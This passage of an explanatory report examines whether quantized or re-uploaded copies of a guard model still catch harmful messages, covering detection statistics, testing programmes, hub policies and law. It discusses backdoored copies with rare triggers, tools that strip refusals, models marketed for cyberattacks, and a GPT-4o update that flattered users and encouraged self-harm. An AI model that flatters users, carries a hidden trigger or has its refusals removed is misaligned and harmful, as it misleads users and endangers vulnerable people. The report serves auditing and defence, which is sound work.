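A tester can compare a copied model with the original by measuring the difference between their two sets of answers, which is close to zero if the models are identical. To check whether the difference is too large to be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates it each time. If the difference before shuffling is higher than 95% of the shuffled results, the models probably differ.

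Cai and colleagues tried this test on services that secretly use an 8-bit version of a model. It detected the change in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often close to 5%, the rate of false alarms. It worked better on two models with 70 billion weights each, but only if the service used the 8-bit version for most requests. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test did no better than chance. The test could also raise false alarms because the same model sometimes looked different when a reputable company ran it with other software.

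Other checks of the text did no better. Classifiers trained to tell a model's answers from those of its 8-bit version were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Scores on standard tests were also too close to tell the models apart. Token probabilities gave the strongest signal, but they varied slightly between machines, and many services don't reveal them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a newer test that is designed to resist evasion and covers jailbroken and fine-tuned models as well as quantized ones.

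These findings are less discouraging for a company that runs a downloaded file, because it can see all of its copy's probabilities and the file can't switch to another model between requests. But a backdoored copy behaves much like a service that very rarely substitutes a different model. A test that fails to detect substitution when one answer in five comes from the wrong model has no real chance of catching a copy that misbehaves on one message in a million.

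### How many test messages are enough

Suppose Wicket misses 5% of harmful messages and the company wants to know if its copy misses 8%. It runs each version on its own random sample of harmful messages. The number of messages needed for each version is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one, in either direction, when there is none. Small differences take far more messages to detect than large ones:

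| Rise in misses | Harmful messages per version |
|---|---:|
| From 5% to 10% | About 430 |
| From 5% to 8% | About 1,060 |
| From 5% to 6% | About 8,200 |

These numbers are for a single overall rate. To detect a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 8% in each combination of Llama Guard 3's 14 categories and eight languages, a tester would need about 119,000 harmful messages. Measuring false alarms would require a separate set of harmless messages.

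Testing the original and the copy on the same messages greatly reduces the number of messages needed. Suppose the copy newly misses 3.5% of the messages and newly catches 0.5%, so that misses again rise from 5% to 8%. A tester who compares the verdicts message by message would need only about 350 messages for the same chance of detection. The tester would also need the original's verdict on each message, which a model card with only two overall rates doesn't include.

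By the same arithmetic, confirming Meta's rise in misses on English prompts, from 5.7% to 6.1%, would take about 54,000 harmful messages per version with separate samples. That rise alone could easily be chance. The increase in misses across all six tests is better evidence that quantization had an effect. If it had none and the tests were independent, misses would rise in all six about once in 64 times.

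Nearly all of Kadadekar's reported changes in refusals are multiples of 1/220, which suggests about 220 requests per copy. With separate samples of that size, a test would reliably detect only drops of about 9 points or more from a refusal rate of 90%. The large losses in AWQ and GPTQ copies are therefore well beyond chance, but the results for 5- to 8-bit copies can't rule out a loss of a few points.

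Some failures should never happen, such as an unreadable reply or a "safe" verdict on a message that the original always catches. If the company sees none in n random trials, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. This comes from asking which failure rate p would give a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a copied model passes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate could be as high as 1%. A school that sends it 10,000 messages a day might then see up to 100 failures a day.

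Random testing is unlikely to find a backdoor with a rare trigger. If one message in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 random messages have about a 1% chance of including it, and reaching a 95% chance would take about three million. A real trigger may be rarer still, because the attacker can choose a phrase that nobody else would type. A backdoor scanner is a better use of the company's time.

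### Existing testing programmes

No organisation appears to routinely test redistributed copies of guard models. Patodiya lists nine earlier studies and tools that ran models or rebuilt files instead of only inspecting them, but none seems to test guard models on an ongoing basis. Patodiya's own screen for broken files uses 15 tasks, all of them in programming.

Kimi Vendor Verifier is the closest thing to a developer's standing check on other people's versions of its models. Moonshot AI published it alongside Kimi K2.6, and it has grown from the tool-calling test into six checks:

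- whether the service enforces the right decoding parameters
- reading text in images
- answering questions about varied images
- solving competition mathematics problems, whose long answers reveal quantization damage that short tests miss
- calling tools
- completing software tasks

Running all six checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics cards each. Moonshot also gives hosting companies early access to new models so they can test their systems before release, and it plans a public leaderboard of their results. But the programme covers companies that host Kimi models, not files that volunteers upload, and none of the checks tests whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

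A similar programme for a guard would be much smaller, because the answers are short and a few thousand messages would reveal most serious faults. Until someone runs one, a small operator may do better to avoid compressed copies. Qwen's smallest guard, with 0.6 billion weights, takes up about 1.2 gigabytes at full precision, compared with roughly 5 gigabytes for a 4-bit copy of the largest. In the technical report, it averages 88.1 on English prompts, against 90.0 for the largest at full precision. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports a wider gap across languages, with 82.6 for the smallest and 87.1 for the largest in loose mode, so the smallest guard suits an English-speaking school better than a multilingual one.

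## Who is responsible for checking a copy

None of the parties that handled Wicket before it reached the homework company has promised that the 4-bit file catches as many harmful messages as the original. Their licences and terms of service mostly leave that check to whoever uses the file next.

### Developers and converters

Developers rarely guarantee even the files they release themselves. Many open-weight models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, under which the developer provides the work "as is" and without any warranty.

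A developer also can't recall a faulty open-weight release. Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025 the company reversed an update to GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because it can't delete other people's copies.

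Signing could also protect developers by helping them show that a faulty copy isn't their own file. But CoSAI greatly overstates this protection when it calls developers who sign "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature wouldn't show that a developer took enough care with the files it did sign, and an industry paper can't grant anyone legal immunity.

The volunteer has few duties. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who changes a file to attach a notice of the change, but not to test the result. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), uploaders are "solely responsible" for their content, which must not be misleading. A page that shows the original model's test results above a set of untested 2-bit files arguably breaks that rule, but such pages are common, and Hugging Face doesn't seem to treat them as violations. CoSAI expects anyone who publishes a modified model to test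 and document it, which is reasonable for a company but hard to demand of an unpaid student with 26,000 models.

### What hubs promise and what they do

Hugging Face provides content "as is" and doesn't guarantee that files are secure or free of errors or viruses. Users download at their own risk and are responsible for any resulting damage. They have a year to sue, and can recover at most what they paid Hugging Face in the previous 12 months, or $50 if the service was free. The cap doesn't apply to fraud, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. These terms date from September 2022. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors such documents, had recorded no change on its *Hugging Face Terms of Service* page by October 2026.

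Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, which is more than it promises to do. According to its *Malware Scanning*, the company warns visitors about an infected file and advises the repository's owner to remove it. This works if the owner uploaded the infected file by accident, but an attacker will ignore the advice, and then Hugging Face staff have to step in. A file with no badge may not have been scanned yet, or its scan may have failed.

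The hub also uses JFrog's scanner. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that it analyses any code it finds inside model files, since such code isn't always malicious. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-analysis service, announced a collaboration with the hub that October. All of these tools look for dangerous code, so none would detect that a guard had stopped recognising threats.

Users can report a repository. Hugging Face's *Moderation* lists the reasons as ethical issue, legal issue, "not working" and other. "Not working" is the closest match for a bad conversion. Reporting a repository opens a public discussion on it, which could warn other users, but the page mentions review by the moderation team only for reports about comments.

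A "Verified" badge on Hugging Face confirms an organisation's identity, but files converted by a verified organisation might still not work. In a forum thread called *Organization Verification*, a user complained that a stranger's account was using their company's logos. Someone replied that anyone can create an organisation under any name, and that this one had no badge. The user could register a different name, ask Hugging Face to arrange a transfer, or write to its legal department. *Advanced Security* describes controls for organisations with a verified domain name as part of Hugging Face's paid plans, so most volunteers who convert models probably have no badge.

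Hugging Face's content policy is stricter than its terms of service. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes bans on malicious code, content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and rewarding people for likes. ConductAtlas also records that the company can ask for changes, lower a model's ranking, remove the model or close the account.

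ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes a clause, apparently written for Australian users, that requires uploaders to reduce the risk that people could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material before they upload it. A hub can therefore demand a safety check in advance. There seems to be no similar rule for conversions, such as one requiring anyone who uploads a compressed guard model to test it first.

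National platforms don't fill this gap. India's AIKosh reviews each model twice before publication, but its terms still disclaim accuracy and security.

### Uncensored models on Hugging Face

The content policy is hardest to apply to models whose makers have removed the refusals, because it forbids models designed for attacks, and a model that answers every question wasn't necessarily designed for that. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could*, reports that the hub had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July. 10a Labs had already counted about 11,600 by March, and its count was probably higher because it searched for many more terms.

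In early October Hugging Face removed a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same uploader stayed online, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader claims that this model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Models that several other accounts openly marketed for cyberattacks also stayed online, including one whose makers claim to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only one model.

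If the name was the reason for the removal, an uploader can easily evade the rule by renaming a model without changing its weights. Hugging Face also seems to enforce the rule inconsistently, since models with similar marketing stayed online.

The main argument for removing these models from a hub is that hosting makes them available to people who couldn't produce them. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but that distributing the result to everyone is different. The models are also becoming more capable. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and in a separate test it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Catherine Flick, a professor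 of ethics and games technology, considers the possible benefits too small to justify the risk.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a tool for removing refusals, argues that an abliterated model is simply "an answering machine". 何 reports that he also believes most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and there seem to be no figures to check it against, but Woodward accepts that security professionals find these models useful for investigating vulnerabilities. Casper and colleagues make a broader case for openness, noting that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. This is a stronger argument for publishing weights than for publishing copies without refusals, though researchers who study how safeguards fail need those copies too.

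Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how abliteration works, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He would like users to be able to customise a model without removing nearly all its restrictions.

Removing models from one site also has limited effect. When Civitai, a site for image-generating models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, its users organised to copy the banned models to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes. A ban on Hugging Face would probably push uncensored models to other sites in the same way. It would still put off casual users, and some models would lose much of their audience by moving to a less convenient site.

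Removing models whose makers advertise them for attacks seems justified, since the policy already forbids them and researchers can use the many others. The case for removing every abliterated model is weaker. Neither step would help the homework company much, because it has no reason to download a model labelled as abliterated.

### NVIDIA's planned purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia may soon own Hugging Face, the largest hub. Taha (2026), in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*, reported the agreement on 3 September. The sale hadn't closed by early December. Nvidia aims to close it in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

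*DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes US Justice Department questions about whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI" and a way to hurt rivals.

In its announcement, NVIDIA promises to keep the Hugging Face hub open to models from every developer and not to require NVIDIA hardware. It also offers to help improve "safety" and "model evaluation", without explaining how. The announcement doesn't mention signatures, scanning or uncensored models. NVIDIA already signs every model in its own catalogue, so it has the experience to bring signing to the hub, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

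The purchase would also create a conflict of interest. NVIDIA describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face. If Hugging Face began ranking or blocking models based on safety tests, NVIDIA would be judging its own models alongside its competitors'.

### The organisation that runs the copy

By default, the homework company has to check the copy. CoSAI makes the user of a model responsible for making sure the finished system meets the relevant standards, even if every signature is valid. Hugging Face's terms also require users to cover its legal costs if their use of the service leads to a claim against it.

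Governments give users similar advice. Australia's eSafety regulator warns that models on Hugging Face can contain viruses and tells people they can see scan results before downloading. A small company can check those results in a minute, but they would show only whether a scanner found malicious code, not which messages the guard misses.

This arrangement makes some sense, because only the operator knows what the guard is for. A miss rate that is acceptable on a forum for adults may be too high for a school. But the operator also knows the least about how the file was made.

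### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider" of a model or system. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a test for when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version:

computing power used to train the modification > ⅓ × computing power used to train the original

Under this test, a volunteer who quantizes a model doesn't become its provider, and neither does someone who uploads an identical copy. Quantization involves no training, and even if the Commission counted the computation of an importance matrix, it would fall far below the threshold. Suppose the original has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, or 7.2 × 10²³ in total, so the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Computing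 the importance matrix by running the model over 100,000 tokens takes only about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, 150 million times fewer.

Wicket may not count as a general-purpose model, because it only labels messages. Whether the act's strictest rules apply to a system depends on what the system is for. A system that grades pupils or decides on admissions is high-risk, and its provider must ensure that it is accurate, robust and secure. That duty would in effect cover any guard inside the system. A chatbot that helps with homework probably falls outside that category, so the act doesn't seem to require anyone to check the company's copy.

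The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products that contain software. Since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and from December 2027 they must also take care that third-party components, including open-source ones, don't make their products insecure. Volunteers who publish software without any commercial purpose are exempt, and hosting files on an open repository doesn't by itself count as selling a product. It is unclear whether weights alone are "software", which the act defines as computer code. Even if they are, the act is about security, so it would cover hidden malware in a copy of Wicket but not a conversion made in good faith that misses 8% of harmful messages instead of 5%.

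The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closer to covering how a model behaves. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A company that builds a free component into a commercial product can be liable if a defect in that component injures someone, but the unpaid volunteer who made the component can't. This gives companies a reason to test the component beforehand, though the directive doesn't require anyone to.

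The EU's Digital Services Act also governs how a hub removes content. ConductAtlas notes that it requires platforms to give reasons for suspending accounts and to offer a way to complain. The Act doesn't require them to search everything they host, and a badly quantized guard model isn't illegal content.

China's rules apply to model behaviour more directly. Its 2023 measures on generative AI make whoever offers a service to the public responsible for what the service produces. Under a technical standard first issued in 2024, the service should refuse at least 95% of a set of at least 500 questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. These tests apply to the finished service, so they would catch a chat model that had lost its refusals during quantization. But the questions partly reflect the Chinese government's political restrictions, and the rules don't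 clearly cover a hub that only offers files for download.

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training a model of Wicket's size would take less than a hundredth of that. Another Californian law, AB 853, will bar sites that offer weights for download from knowingly providing generative systems that leave out the required hidden markings in AI-made images, video and audio, starting in January 2027. That rule concerns the origin of the media and doesn't cover the origin of the weights.

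Federal guidance is closer to what the homework company needs, but it is voluntary. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the National Security Agency and its partners, recommends checking the origin and integrity of model files with signatures and hashes, inspecting imported models in an isolated environment, and retesting a model after any modification. The last recommendation would cover quantization, but no US law appears to require an ordinary company that installs a guard to follow it.

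### Proposals for closing the gap

Four changes could reduce the number of unchecked copies:

| Proposal | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish their own quantized versions | Converting and testing each version, and repeating this after every correction | Developers can't cover every format, and may lose interest in old models |
| Hubs and programs that run models verify files by default | Software changes by a few companies, plus some time to hash large files | Most volunteer copies would probably fail or bring up a warning |
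| Independent rebuilders repeat conversions and publish the results | Downloads and processor time, and somebody to pay for them | An exact match says nothing about whether the model works |
| Testers publish results tied to a file's hash | Labelled test messages and time to run each file | Attackers can prepare for public tests, and rare triggers escape them |

Official versions are the simplest for users, who would need to trust only the developer. Patodiya's results support this, since Qwen's own 2-bit coding model worked and Ollama's version with the same label didn't. But official files can have faults too, such as the false alarms in German from Meta's smallest guard model. The developer therefore still has to publish results for each file.

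Testing every version of a guard model takes a modest amount of work. A converter such as bartowski may offer 23 versions of a model. For each version, a message-by-message comparison on about 350 harmful messages is usually enough to reveal a rise in misses from 5% to 8%. Testing all 23 would take roughly 8,000 one-word answers, plus a similar number to check for false alarms. Separate tests for each language and hazard category would take many more.

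Verification by default would protect people who never think about signatures. Hubs could reject uploads with invalid signatures, as CoSAI recommends, and a program such as llama.cpp could refuse to load an unsigned file. But if it did so today, many users would turn the check off. A more practical start would be to display the signer's name and warn only when a previously signed model arrives without a signature.

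Independent rebuilders would have certified five of Ollama's broken files. They are also least likely to spend time on a specialised guard with a few dozen users.

Of the four, only public test results measure behaviour directly. CoSAI would let anyone sign such results, not just the developer. A user could then look up the hash of a 4-bit copy and find its miss rate, whichever hub it came from. Evaluation Cards' *Get a verified checkmark* offers something similar for developers' own results, a mark for figures that an organisation submits through its Hugging Face account. The mark shows who sent the figures but doesn't confirm that they are right, so users would still have to decide which testers to believe.

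For Wicket, the easiest useful step would be for the laboratory to release one 4-bit file of its own and sign the test results together with the file's hash. The company could then use that file, and the volunteer could compare other conversions with it. Moonshot AI's testing programme shows that a developer will sometimes take on such work when users blame it for other people's faulty versions of its model. A guard creates less of that pressure because operators won't complain about missed messages they never learn about.
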